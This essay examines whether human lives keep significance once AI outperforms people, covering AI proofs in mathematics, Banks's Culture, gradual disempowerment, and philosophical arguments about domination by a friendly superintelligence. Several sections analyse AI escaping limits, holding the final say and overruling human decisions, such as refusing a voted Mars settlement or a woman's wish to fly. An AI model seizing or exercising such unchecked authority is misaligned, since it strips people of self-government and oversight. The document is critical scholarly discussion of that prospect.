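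In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use. They hold that a real solution needs a proof that is both. They compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to "42", the answer a computer gives to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They also reject the advice that mathematicians should keep playing, as chess and Go players do. They accept that playing Go well can be an achievement even in defeat, but deny that mathematics is a game that anyone can win or lose.

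After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede repeated the argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They say a proof is special because, in principle, a person can check it alone without taking anybody's word for it.

They are right that most mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, but "empty" is too strong. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, and so are the hundreds of results that depended on it. Their argument would also do little to protect human mathematicians if machines learned to explain things well, which seems to be happening. McBurnett lists what people did within ten days of the announcement. A team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of its original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State produced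 a readable 73-page account with Claude. About ninety people and their AI agents also examined a rival 940-page proof by a human author, found 293 false statements in it, and showed that it rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

So digesting mathematics is no safer from machines than discovering it was, except that if the goal is human understanding, people have to do the understanding themselves, just as nobody can learn Italian for somebody else. Pagel expects to find unknown connections between branches of mathematics in those millions of lines. Barak believes people will be able to follow such discoveries, because they have always invented abstractions that compress what came before, and undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics with much the same brains as their cave-dwelling ancestors. That may hold for a long time, but it leaves people as readers of mathematics, dependent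 on machines that may be able to produce it without them.

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whose essay McBurnett also discusses, accept that the old rewards are disappearing. They imagine a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once gold is plentiful, fighting over it makes no sense. They hope mathematicians will instead win respect for judgement, teaching and maintaining a shared culture, and they tell the young that there is "no race with AI to win". Etingof has consulted for Anthropic since July, but says he held these views before then.

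### Would it still be fun?

A panel at the July congress came closest to discussing the example future. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asks the panel whether mathematics would still be fun if AI solved problems better than people, came up with more interesting questions and explained the answers better.

Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, doubts that it is useful to debate what happens after such a point. Akshay Venkatesh accepts the premise. In graduate school he met people much better at mathematics than he was, and he was happy to spend his life on a beautiful subject without being the best at it. This is a good answer to the complaint about rank, and much healthier than Lee's remark about an entity that cannot be defeated, but it does not settle Strogatz's question. Venkatesh went on to win a Fields Medal, and even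 a student who is slightly worse than his classmates can prove something that none of them has proved. Strogatz was asking about a world where people can no longer do that.

The panel also discussed what is lost when people no longer do the drudgery. Vakil says nobody needs to make long tables by hand, as Carl Friedrich Gauss did. Alex Kontorovich replies that Gauss might never have noticed how the primes thin out if he had not made his tables, though Kontorovich would still take the technology. His example is a better reason to regret the end of calculation by hand than anything in the story of William Shanks.

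He is more worried about students who let AI do the work, whom he compares to someone who lifts weights at the gym with a forklift. The panellists report that test scores are splitting into two groups. Students who use AI to clear up confusion learn faster than before, while those who use it to do their homework get full marks on the homework but fail the test. This supports Karlan's worry that people will stop doing difficult things.

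Almost everyone worries most about young mathematicians, many of whom wonder whether to stay in the field. Buckmaster, who worked on the fluid equations, called September's results a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) urges senior mathematicians to protect graduate students' ideas and recognise their contributions. Vakil thinks the immediate danger comes from people who use AI as an excuse to cut jobs and graduate places, which he says is already happening. People are doing this harm, and an AI that cared about mathematicians would presumably object to it.

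### Experiments on replacement and self-worth

Lee and the mathematicians are unusual, so experiments on ordinary workers are a useful check. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people to imagine workers being replaced by other people or by robots. Participants generally preferred that other workers be replaced by people, but tended to prefer a robot as their own replacement. Losing a job to a robot seems to hurt a person's self-esteem less, because few people compare themselves with robots, whereas being replaced by a colleague suggests that the colleague is better. Participants still saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future.

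This is mildly good news for the example future, where machines have replaced everybody and money is not a problem. But the participants were imagining losing one job in a world where robots did some jobs and people did others. Lee had a real career to lose, and he did measure himself against the machine.

Santoro and Monin (2023) found that people who had read about advances in AI gave more weight to traits they thought machines lacked, such as morality and a sense of humour, when judging what is essential to being human. Klowden and Tao describe a similar shift in computing, where playing chess well counted as a good measure of intelligence until programs could do it. They ask whether people will have to change the measure again.

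It is only partly fair to suspect mathematicians of doing this now, when they say that understanding matters more than proofs in the same year that machines became better at proofs. Tao and De Toffoli and Duede all cite a 1994 essay in which William Thurston wrote, long before any machine was a threat, that the measure of success is whether mathematicians enable people to understand. Vakil insists that mathematicians have always valued this, but their prizes and jobs mostly went to people who proved things first. They may have held this belief all along and still find it much more attractive now that the alternative is to feel beaten.

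### Limits of this evidence

Machines have overtaken people one field at a time. Lee could turn to lecturing, television and designing board games, and a discouraged mathematician can hope that explaining results will occupy her once proving them no longer does. In the example future, people would have no field left to move to. Machines have not fully overtaken people even in mathematics. Tao (2026) notes in *Math 2.0* that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved however much computing power people apply to them.

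People also still make the rules. They decided how many seconds KataGo could have, and decide who gets a professorship. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI that the International Mathematical Union endorsed this year, says that credit should still belong to humans. Tao can propose that journals refuse unexplained proofs because human editors run the journals, and his plan would be much less useful if AI had the final say.

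The people quoted here chose to speak, and most are eminent and have secure jobs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which reviews many such reflections, warns against treating them as an estimate of what the community thinks. Even good observers disagree about the mood. Howlett, in *The summer AI ate math*, saw a ballroom full of people who felt completely lost, while Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the tone of mathematicians' public responses generally positive and encouraging. Both may be right, since people who fear for their careers have good reason not to say so publicly, where future employers could read it.

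Mathematicians have also had very little experience of this, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only about two weeks old. First reactions can mislead, as the brief upheaval in Go openings did. Lee Sedol kept playing for more than three years after losing to AlphaGo before he decided to stop.

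## Would humanity still shape its own future?

Mathematicians and Go players have fallen behind machines, but they still live in societies that people run. Voters can replace a government that closes a mathematics department. In the example future, AI would have the final say on such matters, so people could no longer decide together what kind of world their grandchildren will live in. That would be a loss for humanity as a whole, and it could happen even if each person stayed free to live mostly as they liked.

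The best-known fictional version of such a future is the Culture, the society run by superintelligent Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman as declared readers of Banks, so some of the people building advanced AI may have the Culture in mind.

### Life among the Minds

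*A few notes on The Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes about thirty trillion people who live for 350 to 400 years in excellent health. They have manners instead of laws, and hardly any crime. Machines do all the necessary work. The Minds run the starships and many of the enormous artificial habitats where most people live.

Banks saw that this would leave people with a problem, because they "hate to feel exploited, but they also hate to feel useless". The Culture's solution is Contact, an organisation that studies other civilisations and sometimes interferes with them for their own good. Some humans work for Contact, and its good works let the rest feel "vicariously useful". The ships do not need humans on board, and Banks describes the status of those who travel on them as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

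Some readers doubt that Contact needs humans either. Many of the novels' heroes work for Special Circumstances, the branch that does Contact's spying and dirty work. Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) calls it a sham, because the Minds could build artificial agents that would do the job better. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series* quotes David Pattie's remark that the main plot of the novel *Excession* is "played out over their heads by the Minds".

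Banks was not troubled by this. He called the Culture "my secular heaven" in a CNN interview quoted in *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008). In an interview published by Roberts (2014), he said that people there make art because they enjoy it, not to show how brilliant they are, since they know that almost any Mind could do it better.

On paper, the people of the Culture also govern themselves. Anyone can call a referendum on anything, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Few real countries have given their citizens as much say over going to war as the Culture did. Before its war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority who voted against declared themselves neutral.

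But machines usually carry out the decisions, and humans serve mainly as "liaison officers". When passengers suggest a detour to watch a supernova, Banks writes, even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen". In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the critic Alan Jacobs concludes that the Minds hold all the power. He notes that they even designed the Culture's language to shape how its speakers think. If he is right, the Minds can respect every vote and still strongly influence what people vote for.

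### The lion in Narnia

Yudkowsky thinks the Minds are the main thing wrong with the Culture. *Amputation of Destiny* compares them to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children arrive in Narnia and fight the White Witch, but Aslan is the one who defeats her. He was leading the armies before the children arrived and has no obvious need of their help. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, since the children could then have led the armies themselves.

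Yudkowsky's complaint about the Minds would still apply if every Mind behaved perfectly, just as Aslan doesn't mistreat the children. The Minds in the novels do sometimes use humans as pawns, but a better-organised society could forbid that.

Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer to have the Culture's technology, wealth, health, long life and freedom with no Minds to take over the role of main character. An imaginary reader objects that the question is silly because nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything else. Yudkowsky answers that this reader has just admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil. Similarly, a patient who would skip an operation if a pill worked equally well doesn't want the operation for its own sake, though he may still be wise to have it.

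Yudkowsky explains the preference by saying that the Minds don't need humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". Contact cannot meet this need, because a Mind could do the same good works faster and better. A small child may be delighted to help make dinner, but an adult who realised that the cook had invented a task to cheer her up would probably feel worse. Yudkowsky adds that rescuing people cannot give life a lasting meaning, because one day there may be nobody left to rescue, so a good life has to be worth living even without the good works.

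These two claims are in tension, because if life in the Culture should be its own justification, it is not obvious why anyone in it must be needed. They are easier to reconcile if being needed means helping to decide what happens rather than having useful work to do. Yudkowsky says that people need "a destiny to make for themselves", and people could have that even if machines did all the cooking and cured all the diseases.

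### A preference of people now alive

Yudkowsky still expects the galaxy to contain greater minds eventually, and would like existing people to grow into them gradually. People created later could be Minds from the start, or could have temperaments that let them live happily alongside Minds that surpass them. The preference for staying the main characters belongs to people already alive, who have ordinary human emotions and have not agreed to step aside.

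Yudkowsky imagines a critic who accuses him of caring too much about the "six billion squishy things" who happen to be alive now, when the future is so vast. He replies that he wants a future that cares about the living, and that stepping on six billion faces would be a bad way to begin it. He also thinks no individual has the right to decide for everyone else that humanity's turn is over. This is one of his reasons for wanting the first superintelligence to have no experiences of its own, if possible.

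The argument rests on what present people want, but it may still hold after they die, because people who grow up without being useful may still wish to be. That wish has lasted about nine thousand years in Banks's novels, though only because he chose to write them that way.

### Should anyone mind losing the lead?

One commenter on the essay asks why the Minds should bother him, writing, "I will not be the main character of the story anyway." The same is true of almost everybody. A bus driver in Leeds, for example, does not decide the course of history and still would not if the Minds left.

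Voting shows why he might still care. His vote will almost certainly never decide a general election, but if the government abolished elections, he could reasonably feel that he had lost something, because Britain's voters together decide who governs them and he is one of them. This is similar to Lederman's feeling of taking part in humanity's joint effort to understand the world. People can share in something without leading it, but only if their group is doing it.

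Another objection is that humanity may never have had the leading role. Yudkowsky himself believes that the universe is so large that it already contains vast numbers of minds far more impressive than his, and he has little sympathy for anyone crushed by the thought. But this objection only answers people who want to be the greatest minds in existence. A superior civilisation in another galaxy does not make decisions for people on Earth. Yudkowsky objects to greater minds on the same "playing field", where they would make the decisions that people would otherwise have made.

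A more serious argument for the Minds is that people need protection from each other. One commenter argues that those who seek power and glory have destroyed many societies, and that human beings need something like the Minds to stop them. In Banks's description, the Culture diverts most would-be emperors into elaborate games. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

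This is a strong reason to want powerful machines, given how many people tyrants have killed. But a machine that only prevented murders and coups could leave everything else to people, and the Minds do far more than that. Protection also depends on the protector's judgement. Jacobs recalls that in *Look to Windward* the Culture secretly interferes in the caste system of another people, the Chelgrians, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. The example is fictional, but it shows why someone might want humans to be able to overrule even a well-meaning guardian.

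A wish to keep the leading role may also deserve little weight. Many aristocrats wanted to keep theirs, but few people now think their wishes should have prevented democracy. A commenter called Robin complains that Yudkowsky merely describes his own tastes, which most of humanity may not share, and asks what the point is of "just hearing his wish lists". Yudkowsky replies that when the question is what people value for its own sake, it is hard to see how anyone could argue except by describing the alternatives vividly and seeing which one people want.

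That is a fair reply, but it means the answer depends on what people want, and they disagree. Banks wanted to live in the Culture. One commenter would welcome superintelligences nearby for the sake of diversity, and another writes, "please send me to the Culture". We can't tell from an essay and its comments how common either view is.

Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "main character", which covers two wishes. One is to be the most important beings around, which resembles the aristocrats' wish, and it is hard to see why anyone should make sacrifices for it. The other is to run one's own affairs, which is more like a colony's wish for independence. People generally respect that wish even when the empire would govern better, and a colony can want independence without wanting to rule anyone else.

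Another comment points out that when a tap breaks, people call a plumber without worrying about their self-reliance. Most would happily leave all the world's plumbing to machines. But a plumber who decided where a family should live, and overruled them when they disagreed, would no longer be providing a service.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future through many small, sensible-looking decisions, even if no person or machine plots to seize power.

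Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters at least as much that these systems cannot run without people. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

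If AI can do all this work better than people, a company that keeps people in charge will lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals may fear neighbours that use AI instead. A minister might ask an AI which laws to pass, then ask it to draft them, and eventually rely on it to explain what the law says. Elections could continue while voters had less and less influence over decisions.

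Trying to fix one part of the problem could make another part worse. For example, if people lost their jobs, the state could tax the profits of AI and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

Much of Kulveit and colleagues' paper is about safety. In what they call absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, and humanity might even die out. Relative disempowerment bears more directly on significance. In that case, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less influence on what the economy does. They say that even if nobody's quality of life fell below its present level, this would be an "enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it had chosen.

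They say little about why that would be so bad for people who are living well, which Yudkowsky's essay partly explains. Their real-world comparison to many Indigenous peoples in North America also helps. These peoples now have modern tools for making traditional art, digital media for spreading cultural knowledge, and closer ties between tribes. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, yet they have little influence within the states that surround them. The comparison is imperfect, because these peoples lost their land through conquest and many are still poor. But Indigenous nations still campaign for self-government while their art flourishes, which suggests that they don't regard the art as a substitute for it.

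In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would let this loss of influence happen. The paper argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe the feedback that would speed it up but not the feedback that would slow it down, in which people notice what new technology is doing to them, argue about it, and organise against it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

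This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, and history has many examples of successful resistance. But much of it worked because someone needed the people resisting. A strike costs an employer money only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where human influence comes from, people would have the most power to object early on, before they had much to complain about. Jedlička's criticism is also about how likely the loss is, not how much it would matter.

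### What people would still decide

The example future avoids the worst of this. Its AI cares about human happiness, so it would not let people starve or devote the economy to projects that had nothing to do with them. People would also strongly influence what happened. If everyone came to love the sea, the AI would presumably build more houses on the coast.

But having an influence is different from deciding. A newborn baby has a big influence on when its parents sleep, but it doesn't make the household's decisions. Suppose a nation voted to spend forty years settling Mars, knowing the work would be hard and many settlers would be miserable. Today it could go ahead, and perhaps regret it. In the example future, the AI could refuse because the project would make people less happy. If parliament debated the refusal for three months, the AI would have the equivalent of 25 years to prepare its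 answer.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to track human influence, such as counting how many major corporate decisions AI makes or checking whether laws have become too complex for people to follow. These measures would help anyone judge a described future, but they could miss the Mars case. If an AI almost always let people have their way, the record would show many human decisions, but not that each one had needed the AI's consent.

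Humanity has never had very firm control over its future, so it would be easy to exaggerate what people would lose. No one chose climate change, and most of the people who fought in the First World War had little say in whether it began. Much of history has been unplanned, and a wise AI might produce results closer to what people want than they have managed on their own. Even so, people have sometimes changed the world on purpose, as when many countries worked together for more than a decade to eradicate smallpox. In the example future, the AI could eradicate the next disease much faster, which would be better for the patients, but humanity would not have done it.

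People could still claim credit for the AI. If they had built it, given it its goal and freely agreed to let it govern, they would have made perhaps the most important collective decision in history. That claim would be much weaker if a few companies had decided for everyone. It would also mean little for people born later, who would have had no part in the decision. Every generation inherits institutions it did not choose, but so far each has been able to change them. In the example future, the AI would decide whether people could take back the final say, even if they voted to do so.

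## Does living under a kind but unchecked power lower human standing?

The AI in the example future could refuse one woman's plan to learn to fly as easily as a nation's plan to settle Mars. Even if it never refused her anything, her position would be odd. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky describing a similar position for humans under computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

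In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a magazine article about an early robot, Darrach (1970) reports that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky worried that a computer in charge of the economy or the nuclear defences might one day put its own efficiency ahead of its ethical obligations. He said that people might never get control back and would survive only if the machines allowed it, adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

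Minsky's remark about pets described the best available outcome of a disaster in which people lose control of intellectually superior beings. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has since welcomed the idea. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes him as saying in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet". Minsky also distinguished being kept from being outclassed. Scientific American quotes an earlier passage in which he predicted that such beings would utterly change people's activities and aspirations, whether or not people kept control of them.

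### What counts as domination

The pets of kind owners have little to complain about in how their owners treat them, so the objection to being one must rest on something else. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers the best-known account of what that is. He belongs to the republican tradition, which in philosophy is a way of thinking about freedom and has nothing to do with the American party. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, relies on Pettit's definition, which has three parts. One party dominates another to the extent that

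1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

The first part is about what the stronger party could do, so a husband who controls all the money dominates his wife even if he has never refused her any. Under the third part, domination concerns particular choices, so an employer might dominate a worker over holiday dates but not over religion.

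Pettit calls interference arbitrary when it is up to the stronger party alone, so that nothing forces that party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A democratic parliament that taxes people need not dominate them, because they can challenge the tax and vote the parliament out. Pettit contrasts this with a rider who lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time.

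The AI's power in the example future can be arbitrary even though it always pursues human happiness, because it acts on its own beliefs about what will make people happy. Suppose the woman who wants to fly would rather risk a crash than live safely on the ground. The AI could stop her from flying, against her own judgement of her interests, and still be doing what its goal requires.

### Why kindness is not enough

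Sparrow applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. His argument has six steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
3. Kindness would affect how it used this ability but would not remove the ability.
4. Such power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions.
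5. To contest a decision effectively, people need some way to stop it, and they could not stop a superintelligence.
6. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree.

Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want, listens to their debates and then carries out their wishes, rather like a good civil service. He sees some merit in this, but he thinks being heard is not enough. A government must justify its actions to its citizens, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to check it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. The AI in the example future would probably listen to complaints more patiently than any minister, but if it still disagreed, its decision would be final.

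On Pettit's definition, a superintelligence would not dominate people who could ignore it or switch it off, however clever it was. Like many writers on superintelligence, Sparrow assumes that a machine that clever could escape any such limits. This assumption is built into the example future, where the AI has the final say.

Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look each other in the eye because nobody needs to grovel to anyone else. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to whoever feeds them, and they might live in fear that it would stop treating them well.

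People in the example future would have little reason to fear or flatter the AI, since it would feed them whether or not they pleased it. Instead, the would-be pilot could best get her way by convincing the AI that she was miserable on the ground. Teenagers learn to do the same with loving parents. They aren't afraid of their parents, but they aren't dealing with them as equals either.

Sparrow argues, less convincingly, that people could not have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because they would not be its equals. But greater ability alone does not make one party the other's master, as the case of the surgeon's patient showed.

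### An AI that could never want to harm anyone

Sparrow admits that republican ideas about liberty are pushed to their limits if engineers could guarantee that a superintelligence would never want to act against people's interests. But he argues that it could still "eat" us if it did want to, so people would remain subject to its whims. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

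An AI that never will want to harm people seems little different from one that never can want to. Either would succeed if it did want to. If that is enough to make the first a master, it seems enough to make the second a master too. Perhaps Sparrow thinks they differ because people's safety would depend on the first AI's continuing good will, whereas the second would have nothing to decide.

He has three doubts about the second machine anyway. It might not count as an agent, and so might not be genuinely intelligent. People probably couldn't impose such limits on a superintelligence. And if they did, its fixed idea of their interests might differ from their own.

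Luck answers the doubt about agency well. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. The worry about a fixed idea of people's interests is harder to dismiss, and it applies to the example future. Even if the AI could never want people to be unhappy, it could still want to keep the pilot on the ground. Its good will would protect people from being eaten but not from being managed. Preventing that would require an AI that is unable to override their choices, and building one is very different from building an AI with good will.

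### The same argument about God

Luck's reply first condenses Sparrow's argument: we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, so we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then replaces the superintelligence in this argument with God.

To avoid disputes about scripture, Luck borrows a minimal conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would know which action was best and have no irrational urges to stop it from acting on that knowledge, so it would also be perfectly good. God must be able to intervene in the world but need never have done so.

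Luck finds no reason why Sparrow's argument would apply to the machine but not to God. God's goodness doesn't remove God's power to interfere, just as a machine's kindness doesn't remove its power. God might consult people before sending a flood, but they could not remove God from power if they objected. God cannot want anything immoral, yet believers still regard God as an agent. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, so anyone who would welcome God, whether or not they believe, must reject one of its premises.

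Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, consider Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. The comparison with God has a practical weakness, because God is good by definition in Luck's argument, whereas people would have to make a machine good and then find out whether they had succeeded. But Luck asks whether people should mind being under a machine that really is friendly, and better engineering would not answer that question.

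### How much freedom to want

Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be free, at least in its unqualified form, and imagines two futures to show why. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and transforms itself with the AI's help. Despite the AI's efforts, luxury slowly corrupts people, until they decide to protect their comfort by attacking any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack.

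Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people. We should therefore want to be "optimally free" rather than maximally free. Being optimally free means having as much freedom as possible while a suitable agent can still step in when that is right.

Luck adds that stepping in is sometimes wrong even when it would prevent a harm. A stranger should not interfere when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly, but should when a parent burns a child with a cigarette. Raising children also gives some support to Luck's claim that domination is sometimes acceptable, though Luck does not claim that adults are like children. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents could avoid dominating their children only by sacrificing more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy. Gheaus concludes that parents should dominate their children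 as little as they can.

The same reasoning applies to a distant alien civilisation advanced enough to interfere with us whenever it liked, and good enough to do so only when it should. Luck finds it suspect, and egregiously human-centred, to wish that no such civilisation existed.

The two futures make a strong case for letting something stop humanity from committing genocide, because the victims have a claim not to be killed, whatever the killers have voted for. But the AI in the example future also has the final say over choices that endanger nobody else, such as flying a small plane over empty country. Luck defends only a ruler that tries to give people as much freedom as possible, whereas that AI tries to make them as happy as possible and would restrict their freedom whenever doing so made them happier. Luck isn't confident that a real friendly superintelligence would try to maximize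 freedom either.

A justified loss is still a loss. Even when a quarantine is entirely right, the people inside it cannot go home. Luck gives good reasons to accept a master in some circumstances, but they do not show that nothing is lost by having one. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have to agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat. The two disagree less about what would be lost than about when the loss would be worth accepting.

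### Hoping that there is no God

Luck treats the hope that God does not exist as an embarrassing result for Sparrow. Kahane (2011) had defended that hope in *Should We Want God to Exist?* thirteen years earlier. He calls the view anti-theism. An anti-theist can accept that God exists and is good, but holds that even a perfectly good God would, just by existing, make things worse in certain ways. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had already written that he hoped there was no God, but he did not explain the feeling.

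Kahane concedes that God's existence would probably make the world better overall. The anti-theist therefore has to show how someone can reasonably prefer a world that is worse overall, much as someone who refuses to kill one person to save five has to explain why saving more lives does not justify the killing.

Kraay and Dragos (2013), in *On Preferring God’s Non-Existence*, sort Kahane's complaints under four headings. The table compares each with the example future.

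| Complaint | If God exists | In the example future |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Some important truths are beyond people | Some of the AI's ideas are probably beyond people |
| Privacy | God cannot help knowing every thought | The AI could learn a great deal about people, but could choose not to look |
| Independence | God created people and keeps them in existence | People created the AI, but they now depend on it for most things |
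| Moral autonomy | People owe God obedience and worship | People owe the AI no worship, but its decisions prevail |

The AI does better than God on most of these, since it did not create people for a purpose of its own and has no obvious claim on their gratitude for existing. But its respect for their privacy would be a favour, because nobody could stop it from watching them.

Kraay and Dragos reject the complaints because nobody has complete privacy or independence in a godless world either. Parents rightly limit their children's privacy, and only an extreme anarchist thinks it is always bad to be subject to laws one did not make. They also argue that a perfect God would allow an evil only for a great enough good, or to prevent a great enough evil, so these drawbacks, if they are evils, could not make the world far worse overall. That last reply depends on God's perfect power and goodness,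 so it does not apply to a machine.

Kahane returned to the subject in *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped* (2018), where he replies that pointing to what suits children doesn't answer a complaint about remaining childlike for ever. The Catholic writer Peter Kreeft, whom he quotes, embraces the comparison and expects people in heaven to be "Happy children, fulfilled children, but children". That description also fits the example future well.

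Kahane's best illustration is a butler who devotes his life to serving his master. People find this distasteful even if the master is kind, because the butler has failed to see that he is his master's equal. Kahane thinks people would be right to consider themselves inferior to God, and that this is part of what makes the prospect of God existing unwelcome. The AI in the example future is more like the butler's master. Nothing in its description gives it a higher moral status than people, so anyone who grovelled to it would be making the same mistake as the butler.

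Kant feared that people who knew for certain that God exists would inevitably become servile. Drabkin argues in *The Moralist's Fear of Knowledge of God* that he was wrong. The same fear could arise in the example future, where nobody could doubt that the AI existed.

Kahane's later paper also argues that most of the good things people hope God would provide, such as eternal life and justice for the wicked, do not require God. One can imagine a heaven that runs perfectly well with nobody in charge, and he thinks people should prefer it to one with a ruler. Yudkowsky's wish for the Culture without its Minds likewise keeps the benefits but removes the unchecked power, as would a wish for the example future with an AI that people could overrule.

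### What is wrong with being lower

Pettit's theory has a weakness here, because almost everyone is within somebody's power. Any three neighbours could overpower a fourth, and no law can make that impossible. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kolodny doubts that anyone could fully resolve a complaint about what others are able to do. He thinks people who are anxious about being under another's will are really objecting to subordination.

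To show that this objection is basic, Kolodny imagines an ideal state that does everything its citizens could reasonably ask and never violates their rights. Most people feel that even this state would need special justification for ruling them. Kolodny argues that this feeling cannot come from wanting better treatment or stronger rights, because the citizens already have both. He thinks it arises because the state puts some people above others. The example future is close to his ideal state, with the AI above people.

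His theory belongs to the relational equality school. Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) attacks philosophers who had defined equality by how goods are divided, for example so that nobody envies anyone else's share. For Anderson, equality is about how people treat each other, and it rules out the idea that anyone is a slave or an aristocrat by nature.

emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019), a series of blog posts on her work, reports that she distinguishes hierarchies of command, standing and esteem. Roughly, these concern who gives the orders, whose interests count and who is admired. The example future scores differently on each. The AI has the last word, but it gives people's interests enormous weight, and they might admire each other as much as people do now. A family dog is in a similar position, since everyone loves it and nobody asks it where to live.

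Kolodny accepts that many inequalities of power are harmless. They matter less when they are brief, easy to escape or limited to certain subjects, and when the people involved also meet as equals in some other role. A conductor may tell a violinist exactly how to play, for example, but they each have one vote as citizens. In the example future, the AI's authority is permanent and covers every subject. People cannot escape it, and they have no other role in which they meet the AI as equals.

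For rulers, Kolodny adds that the people must be able to choose officials, overrule their decisions, and give them directions that they follow. In the example future, people could give the AI directions, but it would follow only those it agreed with.

Having an AI hear and overrule one's arguments, on every subject and for life, seems much closer to having a social superior than to living with a natural hazard, even if the AI feels nothing. One might object that Kolodny is concerned with ranking below another individual, and an AI that felt nothing might not be one. On that view, people would be no more inferior to the AI than sailors are to the sea, and it would be some comfort that nobody enjoyed a higher rank. But the AI, unlike the sea, would consider people's reasons before deciding against them.

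### Significant lives under masters

People in the example future have lost their freedom in Pettit's sense, but their lives have not necessarily lost their significance. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, comes close to saying that the second loss follows from the first. Krook compares rule by a well-meaning AI to conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them in their own interests. Krook holds that no reward could make up for lost autonomy, and that a life without it would lose any coherent meaning for the person living it.

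He also discusses the slave owners of the American South, who defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. His answer shows how badly observers had misread the singing as a sign of happiness, but it does not show that nobody under a master can be happy or live a meaningful life.

History suggests that some people have done significant work while living under another's power. Phillis Wheatley was enslaved in Boston when her poems were published in London in 1773, and people still read them. Frederick Douglass secretly taught some forty others to read while he was still enslaved. Joseph Haydn, who was a servant rather than a slave, worked for the Esterházy princes for almost thirty years and wrote many of his symphonies for them.

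None of this makes slavery less terrible. Kahane quotes Douglass as hating slavery itself, "not its mere incidents". But these lives had plenty of effect and, as far as anyone can judge, meaning too. Their worth was never in doubt, since slaves, as Kahane says, are the moral equals of their masters.

These people lacked social standing. Wheatley's book carried a statement from eighteen prominent Bostonians, including the governor, to assure readers that she had written it. Haydn wore livery, and his first contract forbade him to compose for anyone else without the prince's permission.

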